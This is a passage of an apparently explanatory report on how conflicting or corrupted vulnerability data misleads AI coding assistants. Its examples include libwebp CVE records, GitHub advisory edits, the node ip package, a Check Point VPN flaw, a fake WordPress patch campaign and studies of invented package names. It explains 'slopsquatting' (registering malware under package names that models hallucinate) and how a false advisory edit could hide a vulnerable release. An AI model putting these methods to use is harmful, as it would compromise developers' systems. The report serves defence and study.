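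The Red Hat number appears in Snyk's *Heap-based Buffer Overflow Affecting libwebp package* (2023), which warns readers not to apply the library's version numbers to Red Hat's package. Snyk files this page under the rejected CVE-2023-5129. An assistant that ignored every page about a rejected CVE would miss correct patching advice.

The NVD's entry lists "Debian Linux 12.0" as vulnerable without giving a package name or a fixed version, so a scanner that matches only the operating system could flag a computer both before and after it receives Debian's fix. This is partly a limit of the format, which here identifies a whole operating system, while Debian's own data identify a package.

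### Ranges that contain the wrong versions

Some of the differences are plain errors. The CNA's record gives the affected libwebp range as starting at 1.3.2 and ending before 1.3.2:

1.3.2 ≤ version < 1.3.2

No version satisfies both conditions. The Chrome range has the same fault. The CNA evidently meant "everything before the fix" but put the fixed version in both fields. Software that follows the ranges literally would classify every version of Chrome and libwebp as unaffected, even though a person reading the description would understand that old versions are vulnerable.

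OSV's conversion of the Chrome range introduces a different error. It lists 116.0.5845.187 as both the first and the last affected version, so the fixed release appears to be the only vulnerable one. OSV labels the range "unresolved", but an assistant that receives only the version numbers may not know this.

OSV's record for libwebp has a sound range based on the source code's history. The record also has a list of ten affected versions, which includes 1.3.2, although it has the fix, and omits 1.2.4, which lacks the fix unless a distributor has added it. An assistant that checked the list instead of the range would get both versions wrong. The 1.3.2 entry probably came from the CNA's faulty range.

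The sources also differ on which version introduced the flaw. The NVD and OSV list every version before 1.3.2 as affected, while the rejected record starts at 0.5.0. In a note on Ubuntu's page, Rodrigo Zaiden reports that a published test file triggered the bug in 0.5.0 but not in 0.4.4, though he says he could be wrong. The rejected record is apparently more accurate on this point. Listing every earlier version is cautious when nobody has checked, but it can cause false alarms on very old systems. Alpine Linux's *CVE-2023-5129* displays the rejection notice but still uses the 0.5.0 range to match packages.

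Other differences come from late changes. GitHub reviewed its advisory on 14 September 2023 and has revised it since. The advisory now lists a fixed version of a WebP package for the Go programming language. That version's number contains the date 6 April 2025, about 19 months after the disclosure, so an assistant working from a 2023 copy would miss the fix. The advisory also gives three version ranges for this package. Two end at version numbers containing that date, and the third ends at an ordinary release number, 1.4.0.

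### One bug with scores of 8.8 and 10

The two CVE numbers had different CVSS scores because whoever scored them made different assumptions. CVE-2023-4863 got 8.8 on the assumption that a user has to do something, such as open a web page, and that the damage stays within the vulnerable component's own area of control. CVE-2023-5129 got 10 on the assumption that no user has to do anything and that the damage can spread beyond that area. All the other settings are identical. Under the CVSS formula, removing the need for user action raises 8.8 to 9.8, and also allowing the damage to spread raises the score to 10.

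Both views of user interaction are defensible. Someone using a browser has to load the image, but a web server that resizes uploaded pictures would process it without anyone opening it. Red Hat's notice mentions such servers as well as desktop users. An assistant answering a question about a desktop program should probably use the 8.8 score, and one answering about an image server has reason to treat the flaw as more urgent.

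Verbal ratings vary even more. Chrome's team called the flaw critical, GitHub high and Red Hat important. OSV's *USN-6369-1* shows that Ubuntu rated it medium, although the same record lists a CVSS vector that scores 8.8. Debian's "unimportant" applies only to its Chromium package, which uses the system's libwebp and so becomes safe when Debian updates the library. An assistant that copied that word into an answer about Chromium on Windows would badly understate the risk. Red Hat's *CVE-2023-5129* explains that its scores can differ from the NVD's because they depend on the software's version and how Red Hat built it.

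### How often records disagree

One famous flaw can't show how common such conflicts are, and the rate would depend on what researchers compared. The NVD, GitHub, OSV and CISA all give the libwebp flaw a severity score of 8.8, so a study of scores would find no conflict, even though the five sources in the table each give a different list of affected products.

In *VDB Woes*, a blog series about running vulnerability databases, Jericho (2026) names conflicting information as one of the most common problems, along with slow updates and missing entries. Jericho bases this on experience rather than measurement. Akhoundali and colleagues cite research in which people disagreed about CVSS scores and the same person could give a different score months later. Two databases may therefore differ even when their staff read the same evidence and follow the same rules.

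Akhoundali and colleagues also describe a study by Koscinski and colleagues of 600 CVEs from Microsoft's monthly updates. The study found that measures such as CVSS and EPSS were inconsistent with each other, though some inconsistency is expected because the two measure different things. The sample came from a single vendor, and only 13 of its CVEs were on CISA's list of exploited flaws. The study is weak evidence about how often databases disagree on affected versions, which matters more for the engineer's question.

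### The NVD's backlog and its missing fields

Records can also differ because one is unfinished. The US Commerce Department's inspector general examined the NVD in *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026). According to Help Net Security's *How NIST fumbled management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), NIST's contract for the analysts who enrich records lapsed in February 2024, and the NVD was understaffed until late November. The backlog grew from around 13,000 vulnerabilities to more than 27,000 by the end of 2025.

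The inspector general found that NIST had two years' notice that it would need a new contractor. NIST's analysts also spent much of their time calculating severity scores, although nearly 80% of submissions already had one. CISA ran its own enrichment programme with the same contractor, and the two agencies often duplicated each other's work. The libwebp record has scores from both, with identical settings. An assistant shouldn't assume that two such scores are independent judgments.

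More staff might not have been enough for NIST to keep up. NIST reports that it enriched nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. In May 2026 the inspector general projected that the year's total of reported vulnerabilities would pass 60,000. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the total had passed 100,000 by 18 November. At its 2025 pace, NIST could have enriched fewer than half of them.

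Under the policy that NIST adopted in April 2026, the libwebp flaw would still get priority because attackers exploited it and because it affects web browsers, which count as critical software. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (2026) lists the full criteria, which cover libraries only when critical software contains them and needs them to operate. A flaw in an image library used mainly by photo editors might not get priority, and its NVD entry could lack a product list.

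That gap would spread to other databases. OSV labels its sound libwebp range as derived partly from product data in the NVD's format. The CNA's record contains no such data, so OSV apparently got the range from the NVD. Without the NVD's data, OSV would have had only the CNA's impossible range and whatever it could work out from the link to the fix. An assistant that checked OSV because the NVD lacked this information might find it missing there too.

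Backlogged records that the NVD published before 1 March 2026 are now marked "Not Scheduled", and NIST will consider enriching them only as resources allow. CVEs on CISA's list of exploited flaws were never part of this backlog. Users can email NIST to ask it to enrich a particular record. An assistant that finds an empty product list can check the record's status to see whether NIST has analyzed it.

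The NVD's status labels can also mislead, since a "deferred" record may still have product data. Akhoundali and colleagues counted 94,568 deferred CVEs in the NVD in early 2026, or 28% of the 332,207 in their data, and another 28,394 that were awaiting analysis. They describe deferred records as ones that NIST doesn't prioritize for enrichment. In April, however, NIST announced that it would relabel the CVEs it had deferred in 2025 as "Modified After Enrichment", so most of the 94,568 probably do have product data, though it may be out of date.

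NIST used to reanalyze every enriched record that somebody later changed. It now does so only if it learns of a change that materially affects its own data. If a CNA first described a flaw as a browser problem and later added the library behind it, that would surely qualify, but somebody at NIST would have to notice the change or get an email about it. Until then, an assistant could find the library in the CNA's record and only the browser in the NVD's, and nothing in the product list would show which record was newer. Poireault (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* that NIST began asking the public in August how to modernize the database.

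## Edited and copied advisories

GitHub announced in February 2022 that outsiders could suggest corrections to its advisory database (GitHub, 2022). If GitHub's staff accept a correction, it can reach automatic scanners. Other web pages that copy or retell an advisory don't go through this review, so they can keep a mistake that GitHub has corrected or add new ones.

### From a suggested edit to a security alert

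According to GitHub's instructions, anyone can suggest a change to an advisory by filling in a form with the change and the reason for it. GitHub turns the form into a pull request in a public repository, where its Security Lab's curation team reviews it. If the advisory began in a GitHub repository, GitHub also tags the original publisher, who may comment but doesn't have to. The instructions include no such step for advisories that GitHub imported from the NVD.

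Contributors can't edit EPSS scores, which GitHub takes from the organisation that produces them. According to GitHub's *Advisory Database*, GitHub also can't accept changes to advisories outside the package systems it supports, such as npm for JavaScript and pip for Python. So nobody could use this route to alter the entry for a flaw in Cisco ISE.

GitHub's advisories use the OSV format, so other databases and tools can easily import them. Dependabot, GitHub's own alert service, uses reviewed advisories to warn projects about vulnerable packages. Dark Reading's *GitHub Opens Security Database to Community Contributions* reports that npm and NuGet, which distribute JavaScript and .NET packages, also use the advisories in their audits. One accepted edit can therefore change the results an engineer or a connected assistant gets from several tools, even if neither opens the advisory.

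*Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) counted 35,774 reviewed advisories on 23 September 2026, a small part of the database. Help Net Security's *In GitHub’s advisory pipeline, some advisories move faster than others* describes a study of 288,604 advisories published from 2019 to 2025, of which GitHub had reviewed 23,563, or about 8%.

The other 92% may still be accurate. *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline* (2026) gives three reasons why an advisory may stay unreviewed: GitHub hasn't got to it yet, it doesn't affect a supported package, or it doesn't describe a valid vulnerability. GitHub's *A year of open source vulnerability trends* also warns that the "unreviewed" label can mislead. An assistant that distrusted every unreviewed advisory would distrust accurate entries about firewalls and operating systems, which GitHub has no reason to review.

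GitHub's reviewers have become much busier. GitHub's yearly figures total about 24,300 reviews from 2020 to 2025. Subtracting that total from the September count suggests that GitHub reviewed around 10,000 advisories in the first nine months of 2026, about twice as many as in any earlier full year. The cloud-security company Aviatrix, summarising a GitHub post, puts the total for May 2026 at 1,560, a record and about five times the usual monthly output. That is consistent with GitHub's average of roughly 340 a month in 2025. Aviatrix also mentions longer review times and a backlog.

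A malicious contributor could use the same form to submit a false edit. The most damaging edit would probably be a small one, such as lowering the fixed version number so that scanners stop flagging a vulnerable release. This is an inference from how the process works, not a report of an actual attack. GitHub's reviewers would have to approve the change, and the pull request would leave a public record. An honest mistake could do the same damage, and reviewers with a backlog have less time to catch either.

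Even a suggestion that GitHub rejects could mislead an assistant. The pull request is public before anyone reviews it, and its web address includes the name of GitHub's official database. An assistant that searches for a CVE number might find the proposed text and mistake it for the advisory. The assistant should check whether GitHub merged a pull request before using anything from it.

### The 9.8 score for the npm package "ip"

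A dispute over a small JavaScript package called ip shows that GitHub also changes advisories to correct them. The package's isPublic() function checks whether an internet address is public or private, but it misclassified some addresses written in unusual ways. For example, it classified 0x7f.1 as public, though this is another way of writing 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses for itself. If a program used isPublic() to screen addresses supplied by strangers, an attacker might make the program send requests to its own private services, an attack called server-side request forgery (SSRF).

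OSV's *CVE-2023-42282* (2024) lists MITRE as the CNA and dates the record to 8 February 2024. The next day, Mühlenhoff (2024) copied an early version of the description into a Debian bug report, *Bug#1063535*. In that version, an attacker could "execute arbitrary code", but in the current one the package only "might allow SSRF". OSV's entry still has a score of 9.8, which is based on a high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability and fits the early description much better than the current one.

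The package's maintainer, Fedor Indutny, disputed the severity. At the end of June 2024 he made its GitHub repository read-only (Gooding, 2024, *node-ip Maintainer Restores GitHub Repo After Archiving Due to Overblown CVE Rating*). He restored it a week later, after GitHub lowered the severity in its advisory.

It is less clear whether an outsider's edit led to the lower rating. A list of references on GitHub includes pull request 3504, in which the user G-Rath proposed a change to this advisory. Vulners' *GHSA-78XJ-CGH5-2H22*, a copy of the advisory, links to a comment on the same pull request. Neither link shows that the proposal concerned the severity. Gooding's account establishes only that GitHub changed a rating after a maintainer contested it.

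The correction didn't reach every database. OSV last modified its entry in October 2026, more than two years later, and the score was still 9.8, probably because OSV generates this entry from the CVE record rather than from GitHub's advisory. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-42282* also rates the flaw 9.8 and "critical", while Debian's *CVE-2023-42282* calls it a "minor issue". An assistant asked how urgent the update is could give opposite answers depending on which entry it retrieved.

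GitHub's advisory is more useful than any of the scores for deciding whether a program is exploitable. According to the copy on Vulners, the flaw is a security problem if a program passes user input to isPublic() and relies on the result to protect sensitive code. An assistant with access to the company's source code could search for such calls. It would also have to search the packages the company uses, since other packages, such as socks, depend on ip.

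The CVE description is unreliable for patching because it covers only versions before 1.1.9. INCIBE's product list also includes version 2.0.0, and GitHub's advisory lists two fixed versions, 1.1.9 and 2.0.1. An assistant that checked 2.0.0 against the description alone would conclude it was safe.

### Explanations of a Check Point flaw

Many sites publish their own explanations of new vulnerabilities, and some use language models to write them. Explanations of CVE-2026-50751, a flaw in Check Point's VPN products, show what can change when sites describe a vulnerability in their own words. It isn't known whether people or models wrote the explanations compared here, but an assistant that retrieved them would take in the same errors either way.

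Check Point's *Security Advisory* describes a mistake in how its products validate certificates when set up to use IKEv1, an outdated method of starting an encrypted connection. An attacker can open a VPN session without a valid password but needs further steps to reach internal resources or gain more privileges. Check Point knew of attacks on a few dozen organisations. Help Net Security's *Researchers release details, PoC for exploited Check Point VPN flaw (CVE-2026-50751)* adds that at least one incident was linked to an affiliate of the Qilin ransomware group.

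CSA Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in Check Point VPN*, a government notice, lists the affected versions by both release number and hotfix level. Three explanations of the flaw differ from these accounts: Daily Security Review's *Check Point VPN CVE-2026-50751 Exploited by Qilin Before Patch Release*, The CyberSec Guru's *The VPN Authentication Bypass That Let Ransomware Actors Walk Right In* and Hive Pro's *From Zero-Day to Ransomware*.

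| Detail | Vendor, government or news account | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Who used the flaw | At least one incident linked to a Qilin affiliate | Daily Security Review: Qilin affiliates had access to target organisations for five weeks |
| What the attacker gets | A VPN session, with further steps needed | The CyberSec Guru: a "shell session" on the VPN gateway |
| Where the flaw is | Check Point's certificate validation | The CyberSec Guru: the key exchange protocol |
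| Affected versions | R82 with hotfix level 103 or below, R81.20 with 141 or below, and others | Hive Pro: R82, R81.20 and others, without hotfix levels |

The first two changes could mislead an assistant helping to detect an attack. The five weeks roughly match the period of known exploitation, since Rapid7 dates the earliest case to 7 May 2026 and Check Point released its patch on 8 June. But if an assistant attributed all of those attacks to Qilin, it might look only for signs of Qilin's ransomware, find none and declare the company unharmed. An assistant that looked for a shell session, in which an attacker types commands on the gateway itself, could overlook the VPN logins that Check Point describes.

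A flaw in the protocol could also affect other manufacturers' VPNs, so The CyberSec Guru's version might lead an assistant to tell those manufacturers' customers to look for a Check Point hotfix. Hive Pro's list causes the same problem as the NVD's Debian entry for libwebp. A company that has installed a later hotfix is still running R82, so it still matches the list.

Other explanations are more careful. Halting Problems warns against attributing all the exploitation to Qilin and lists the settings that make a system vulnerable. Its severity score, 9.3 under CVSS 3.1, matches the one in MITRE's *CVE-2026-50751*. MITRE's copy of the record also has a 9.3 under CVSS 4.0, but an assistant shouldn't present that score as confirmation of the first, because the two are based on different assumptions. The 4.0 score assumes a high impact on the system's integrity and a low impact on its availability,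 while the 3.1 settings that Halting Problems prints assume a low impact on integrity and none on availability.

### Many retellings of one investigation

One of the ChocoPoC repositories claimed to exploit this same Check Point flaw, and YesWeHack apparently misdated that repository to 2025. Such an error can help show whether retellings copy mistakes. The five retellings examined next don't repeat it, but none of them dates the repositories, so their writers may not have noticed it. The retellings do introduce other changes, some of which matter more than a wrong year.

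LinuxSecurity's *Trojanized GitHub PoC Repositories Deliver ChocoPoC Malware to Security Researchers* leaves out the malicious dependencies, the central feature of the attack. It advises researchers to start by inspecting the PoC's code for disguised commands and unexpected network connections, but this inspection would not have exposed ChocoPoC. Its other suggestions, to use disposable virtual machines and watch outgoing traffic, would help somewhat more.

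UT Austin RSOC claims that the exploits worked, but that claim doesn't appear in YesWeHack's report. Penligent, whose account of the dependencies is accurate, warns readers not to assume they did. If some didn't, someone who ran one against a vulnerable server may have infected their own computer and wrongly concluded that the server was safe.

UT Austin RSOC also suggests that the attackers used compromised legitimate accounts, which would make the repositories look more credible. YesWeHack calls the accounts compromised in one place but elsewhere describes them as disposable and apparently created from leaked email addresses. The difference affects how an assistant should check an author, because a stolen account could be years old, while the account behind the Joomla repository had existed for only two weeks.

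Aviatrix's summary of the campaign lists keylogging, screen capture and a "reverse shell", a direct connection from the victim's computer that lets the attacker type commands. Aviatrix also estimates three days of downtime and a loss of $50,000. None of this is in YesWeHack's report. Aviatrix also cites two news sites, so some of the details may come from them, but it gives no basis for either estimate. An assistant writing a report for a company's managers could easily quote the $50,000 as a measured loss. A detection rule that looked for a reverse shell might also miss ChocoPoC, which collected its commands from Mapbox.

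The retelling openly labelled as AI-written, ThreatCluster's *ChocoPoC RAT Targets Vulnerability Researchers via Trojanized PoCs* (2026), stays closer to the original. It changes "roughly 2,400" downloads to "over 2,400" but describes the dependencies correctly. Its timeline has the right year for the Check Point flaw because it lists the dates the CVE records appeared, not the dates of the repositories.

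Several sites carry the story twice. ThreatCluster has another summary, *ChocoPoC Malware Targets Cybersecurity Researchers via Trojanized GitHub Exploits* (2026), which gives the same time of first sighting. Aviatrix also has a second page. Expert Insights' *Credential Stealer Hidden In Fake PoC Code Targets Security Researchers* (2026) also appears under a different headline. OffSeq has two entries drawn from the news site BleepingComputer, *New ChocoPoC malware targets researchers via trojanized PoC exploits* and *ChocoPoc malware delivered via trojanized exploits on GitHub*. River's *ChocoPoC Malware* (2026) repeats an account published by the software company Hexnode, apparently with few changes.

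That makes ten pages from five sites, all based on the investigation by YesWeHack and Sekoia. They could fill the first page of an assistant's search results. Software that removes exact duplicates would probably keep most of them, because the titles, dates or wording differ. River's version is dated 19 August 2026, seven weeks after the original report, so an assistant that gives more weight to recent sources might rank it above YesWeHack's own account or even treat it as news of a second campaign.

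Both Hexnode versions wrongly state that the malicious package frint arrived when victims cloned a repository (copied its files to their own computers). Cloning doesn't install a project's dependencies. One of OffSeq's entries states that the malware started once the packages were installed, but it did nothing until the exploit ran.

If an engineer who cloned one of the repositories but never installed or ran anything asks whether the computer is infected, an assistant relying on Hexnode could tell the engineer to wipe a clean machine. YesWeHack's report should lead to the right answer, but only if the assistant reads far enough. According to an early sentence in the report, the infection begins when the victim installs the dependencies, and the explanation that the malware waits for the exploit comes later.

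## Fake patches and invented packages in remediation advice

Installing a fake patch can infect a clean computer. In December 2023, attackers emailed WordPress administrators about a supposed critical flaw in their websites, CVE-2023-45124, and offered a malicious plugin as the patch. Language models can also recommend remedies that don't exist by inventing a package name or the number of a fixed version.

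### The WordPress patch

Wordfence, which makes a WordPress security plugin, warned in its *PSA* that the fake patch created a hidden administrator account and sent the site's address and the new password to the attackers. The patch also downloaded a back door that gave them control of the site's files and database.

The email linked to a copy of WordPress's official plugin directory. Sucuri's *Analysis of the Fake WordPress CVE-2023-46182 Patch Plugin & Phishing Campaign* reports that one of the addresses differed from that of WordPress's real Canadian site only by a hyphen in place of a dot. The page claimed more than 500,000 installations in two days. Its reviews were copied from those of another plugin, Jetpack, with the name changed, and a script always showed the latest update as two days old. Jong (2023), in *Fake CVE Phishing Campaign Tricks WordPress Users Into Installing Malware*,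 adds that the page listed well-known WordPress contributors as the plugin's authors. An assistant that judged the plugin by its popularity, reviews and authors would have found nothing wrong.

Looking up the CVE number would have made the email more believable. A CNA called Fluid Attacks had reserved the number on 4 October 2023, so the official CVE site showed it existed but gave no details. As Sucuri points out, an administrator could easily think that WordPress was fixing the flaw before announcing it. But a reserved number doesn't identify the affected product, and nothing connected this one with WordPress. The attackers later switched to another reserved number, CVE-2023-46182.

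Jong explains that WordPress fixes flaws in its core software by releasing a new version, and would never ask anyone to install a patch like this one. Checking WordPress's own site, without using the link in the email, would have exposed the fraud because no such release was there.

Whether a web-searching assistant would have made this check probably depends on when and how somebody asked. Vulners' *CVE-2023-45124* dates Wordfence's warning to 20:06 on 1 December, the day researchers began reporting the emails. From that evening, a search for the CVE number could have found the warning. Earlier in the day, the assistant would have had to look for a WordPress release instead. Opening the fake page might not have helped, because it was blank for anyone who had not first visited a CAPTCHA page. An administrator who asked "is this email genuine?" would have given the assistant a reason to investigate,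 but one who asked "how do I install this plugin?" might just have received instructions, and an agent with access to the site might have installed it. None of the companies that analysed the campaign reports testing an assistant on it.

An assistant can still give wrong advice about this CVE number today. OpenCVE's *CVE-2023-45124* (2023) shows the record as rejected and explains only that it is a duplicate, without identifying the original. Positive Technologies' *PT-2023-29423 · WordPress · Wordpress* (2023) correctly describes the phishing campaign, but it lists WordPress as the affected product and says no information is available about a fixed version. An assistant that received only the product listing and the note about fixes could report an unpatched flaw in WordPress. Positive Technologies also suggests disabling recently installed plugins, but the malicious plugin hid itself from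 the list where an administrator would normally find it.

AppSecure's page on the same CVE number is labelled as AI-generated and says that no detection guidance applies because the record is rejected. This is bad advice for anyone who installed the plugin. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing Fake CVE Phishing Campaign Targeting WordPress* (2023) tells administrators to look for a file called wp-autoload.php, but even this check would miss later infections. Sucuri found that newer versions of the plugin derived the names of the back door and the hidden account from the site's address, so the names differed from site to site.

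The campaign seems to have had few victims. Sucuri did not find the plugin on any of the sites it worked on that December, and Wordfence found no infections among its users. However, the plugin displayed a message that the patch had succeeded, so some victims may not have asked for help.

### How models invent packages

A language model writes package names, like all its text, by predicting what is likely to come next. Package names follow patterns, so a wrong guess can look plausible. For example, many JavaScript packages for the monitoring system OpenTelemetry begin with "@opentelemetry/". A model asked to set up OpenTelemetry produced "@opentelemetry/auto", which doesn't exist. A model may also try to install a package under an informal name used in tutorials in its training data.

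If a model invents a package name that nobody has registered, the installation fails and the user loses a few minutes. But an attacker can ask models many programming questions, note the packages they invent, and publish malware under those names. The next person who gets the same answer and follows it installs the malware. Nesbitt (2025), in *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion*, says this attack was named "slopsquatting" in a conversation with Seth Larson about package registries' logs of failed requests. Those logs could show which missing names people try to install, and so which would be most valuable to an attacker.

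One demonstration suggests that the attack could work. Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* reports that the researcher Bar Lanyado noticed models kept recommending a package called "huggingface-cli". He published a harmless package under that name and counted 30,000 downloads in three months. As with ChocoPoC, that count may include downloads by automated tools.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, made the first large measurement of how often models invent packages. They had 16 models write 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript, then compared the packages the models recommended with the registries' lists. At least 5.2% of the packages from commercial models and 21.7% of those from open-source models didn't exist. The models invented 205,474 different names.

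An invented package name is more useful to an attacker if it keeps coming back. According to Socket, a software-security company, the researchers took 500 prompts that had produced invented packages and reran each one ten times. *Package Hallucinations* (2025), the researchers' own summary of the work, reports that about 45% of the invented names came back every time and about 60% at least once. But each test repeated exactly the same prompt. Two engineers with the same problem would word their questions differently, so the names would probably recur somewhat less reliably in real use.

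### Invented packages in 2026

Those models date from 2023 and 2024. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five newer ones: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned didn't exist, and between 2.2% and 3.4% of their answers contained at least one invented package.

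DeepSeek's model, the only one of the five with open weights, had a rate of 4.8%, so the best open models no longer do much worse than commercial ones. Churilov also concludes that the newer models are about as accurate as the best commercial models of 2024. That comparison is less certain, because he took package names only from install commands and code, while Spracklen and colleagues also asked each model to list packages that might help.

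All five models invented the same 104 package names, so one malicious package could reach users of several companies' models. Those names account for 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions of invented packages, or 42%. Attackers couldn't register all 104, though, because four are reserved for the Ember project and PyPI also blocks some names.

Twenty-five of the 2,282 package names the models invented appeared in a registry within about six months. At least one carried malware, one was an empty package and another was a placeholder. Churilov didn't inspect the files in the other 22, some of which may belong to researchers or honest developers. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

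An earlier version of the paper gave higher rates, from 4.6% to 6.1%, and 127 shared names. Part of the difference arose because Python programs often load a package under a different name from the one used to install it, and the earlier versions had counted some of those names as inventions even though the code was correct.

The models Churilov tested worked from memory, without searching the web. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested retrieval on eight small open models. Retrieval cut the share of invented Python packages from 24.7% to 11.5%, which is a big improvement but still more than one package in nine. A company that runs a small model on its own computers for privacy shouldn't assume that the rates for larger models apply.

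The 2024 and 2026 studies used general programming questions, not requests for security fixes. Most fixes are new versions of a package the company already has, so a model doesn't need to name another one. The risk of an invented package is greater when developers have abandoned the original and the assistant has to recommend a replacement.

### Versions that don't exist and upgrades that don't help

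A model can also invent a version of a real package. This is usually less dangerous than inventing a package, because only the package's owners can publish new versions. The installer reports an error, and the vulnerable version stays in place.

The largest measurements come from Sonatype, which sells package-version data for AI agents and so benefits if models do badly without it. Its *From Guesswork to Grounded* gave GPT-5 the names and current versions of 36,870 packages from real business applications and asked which version of each to use. GPT-5 couldn't look anything up, and 27.8% of the versions it recommended didn't exist. It also had to state its confidence, which was informative.

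| GPT-5's stated confidence | Recommendations | Versions that didn't exist |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1,359 | 1.7% |
| Medium | 23,463 | 19.2% |
| Low | 12,048 | 47.4% |

An assistant that leaves out the model's uncertainty would therefore hide useful information. But a company that accepted only high-confidence answers would get advice on fewer than 4% of its packages.

Newer models invent fewer versions. Sonatype's *Making AI Software Development Safe at Machine Scale* compared seven models on about 37,000 packages, and the best had an error rate of about 6%. The newest models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, also advised keeping the current version about a third of the time, roughly twice as often as the older ones. That advice was usually harmless, since 93% to 95% of those packages had no known vulnerabilities. But the most cautious models' advice would still have left 800 to 900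 critical or high-severity vulnerabilities unfixed.

Claude Opus 4.6 advised no change for 603 packages with critical or high-severity flaws. Gemini 3 Pro gave the same advice for 356 of them, so asking it for a second opinion would have caught fewer than half of the mistakes.

For 345 packages, GPT-5 recommended versions that existed but were less secure than the ones they would replace. Its recommendations included version 5.0.1 of color, a JavaScript package that attackers had hijacked to steal cryptocurrency. Sonatype says the hijacking happened after GPT-5's training data ended, so the model probably guessed the next version number and happened to name a malicious release.

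Sonatype recommends its own data as the solution. It gave GPT-5 Nano, a small model, a tool that looks up versions in Sonatype's database and tested it on 397 difficult packages. The rate of nonexistent versions fell from 88.9% to 6.8%, well below the 32.0% for Claude Opus 4.6, which had no tool. However, Sonatype had chosen more than half of the packages partly because GPT-5 Nano had invented versions for them before, which inflated the model's rate without the tool. The test is good evidence that models need current data, but not that the data must come from Sonatype, because a free registry lookup also reveals whether a version exists.

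Sonatype's figures for remaining vulnerabilities deserve more caution. The company reports that the newest models' advice would leave about 4,100 to 4,200 critical and high-severity vulnerabilities across all the packages. Lower on the same page, the totals for the seven models run from about 10,830 to 14,325, and the company doesn't explain the difference. It also measures success with its own security score, which naturally favors recommendations built from the same data.

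Independent work supports the main concern. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) examined the library versions that models specify when they write code. With one style of prompt, between a third and more than half of the tasks included a version with a known CVE, and most of those versions had flaws rated critical or high. This is weaker evidence about patch advice because the models were asked to write new programs, not to fix a vulnerability.

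That study also found that for 95% of the vulnerable versions, every release in the same major series (versions that share a first number) had a known CVE. A small upgrade, such as from 4.1 to 4.2, would still have left the program with a known CVE. Developers often change how a library works between major series, so the secure version may break the program that uses it.

Sonatype is more optimistic and estimates that non-breaking upgrades could remove 60% to 70% of the serious vulnerabilities that models leave behind. Both findings may be right, because Sonatype counts an upgrade that fixes three of four flaws as progress, while the independent study looked for versions with no known flaws. The samples also differ, since one consists of packages in business applications and the other of versions that models chose.

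There is less evidence about how often recommended upgrades break programs. Sonatype instead estimates the labor that upgrades require. It calculates that moving every package to the latest version would take 314 hours per application, while following GPT-5's advice would take about as long as Sonatype's most secure option, which takes under 200 hours. These estimates are based on known differences between versions and provide little evidence about whether a particular company's program would still run.

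### A wrong fix that passes the scan

Remediation advice can recommend a published version that is still vulnerable. For example, version 1.1.8 of the JavaScript package ip misclassifies some private internet addresses as public. The CVE description for this flaw lists only versions before 1.1.9, but 2.0.0 is also affected and needs an upgrade to 2.0.1. A company relying on that description could move from 1.1.8 to 2.0.0 and still have the flaw.

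A blogger reads the description, assumes that every higher number is safe, and tells readers to install 2.0.0. The company's assistant retrieves the post and repeats the advice, and an engineer installs 2.0.0. The company's scanner takes its affected range from the CVE description, calculates that 2.0.0 is higher than 1.1.9, and reports that the flaw is gone. The assistant then presents the scan as proof that its advice worked. (The blogger and the company are invented, but the version numbers are real.)

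The scan doesn't confirm the advice because both rely on the same mistake. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* sensibly recommends checking versions with a scanner or OSV, but an assistant that got its answer from OSV needs to check it somewhere else. The engineer has four other checks, and their results, given below, follow from GitHub's advisory.

| Check | Result for version 2.0.0 | What it can miss |
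|---|---|---|
| Look up the version in the registry | Passes, because the version exists | Real versions that are vulnerable or malicious |
| Read the advisory from the vendor or project, or GitHub's reviewed one | Fails, because the fix is in 2.0.1 | Mistakes in the advisory |
| Compare the code with the fixing commit | Fails, because the correction is missing | A correction that doesn't fully work |
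| Test the function after the upgrade | Fails, because it still treats 0x7f.1 as public | Cases that the test doesn't include |

A registry lookup takes seconds and catches invented versions, but it doesn't show that a package is safe. Spracklen and colleagues warn that once an attacker has registered an invented name, the lookup will succeed and the malware will install normally. The assistant should therefore also check who published the package, how old it is, and whether OSV lists it as malicious. A package first published two weeks ago is a reason for caution, but a two-week-old version of an older package isn't, since security fixes are usually new.

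The advisory has to come from an address that the engineer or assistant found independently. In the WordPress case, the fake page looked like the vendor's own, and an engineer would have had to visit the real site to find out that WordPress had released no such patch.

An assistant can check whether a flaw has been repaired by comparing the installed code with the fixing commit, which is the source code change that repaired it. This does not rely on version numbers, so it also works for backported fixes, such as Debian's for libwebp. The assistant should examine the package it downloaded, not just the project's public repository, because an attacker can publish a package whose contents differ from the repository's. The comparison is much harder when the package contains only compiled code.

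An engineer should make these three checks before installing anything, because some packages run code during installation. Spracklen and colleagues recommend that a person approve every new package and that developers record a digital fingerprint of each one, so that the installer rejects an altered copy. A company could reasonably let an agent upgrade packages already in use once the new version has passed the checks, but require it to ask before adding a package with an unfamiliar name.

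After the upgrade, the engineer can call isPublic() with the address 0x7f.1, which the function should classify as private. Running the same call on version 1.1.8 first would confirm that the test can detect the flaw. Other unusual spellings are also worth trying, because a fix for one may not cover the rest.

The test has to run inside the company's program. JavaScript projects can contain several versions of the same package, and another package, such as socks, may have its own old copy of ip. A test of the new copy would then pass while the program still used the old one. The engineer should also run the program's ordinary tests, since moving from series 1 to series 2 could break something unrelated to security.

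## What models do when a source contradicts their training

A language model can read a correct advisory and still answer from what it learned in training, or drop a correct answer after reading a bad page. Researchers call a disagreement between retrieved text and a model's training, or between two retrieved texts, a knowledge conflict. The model's best response depends on which side is wrong.

| Situation | Example | Best response |
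|---|---|---|
| The source is right and the model is out of date | The model learned the old 9.8 score for curl's CVE-2020-19909, and the NVD now gives 3.3 | Accept the source |
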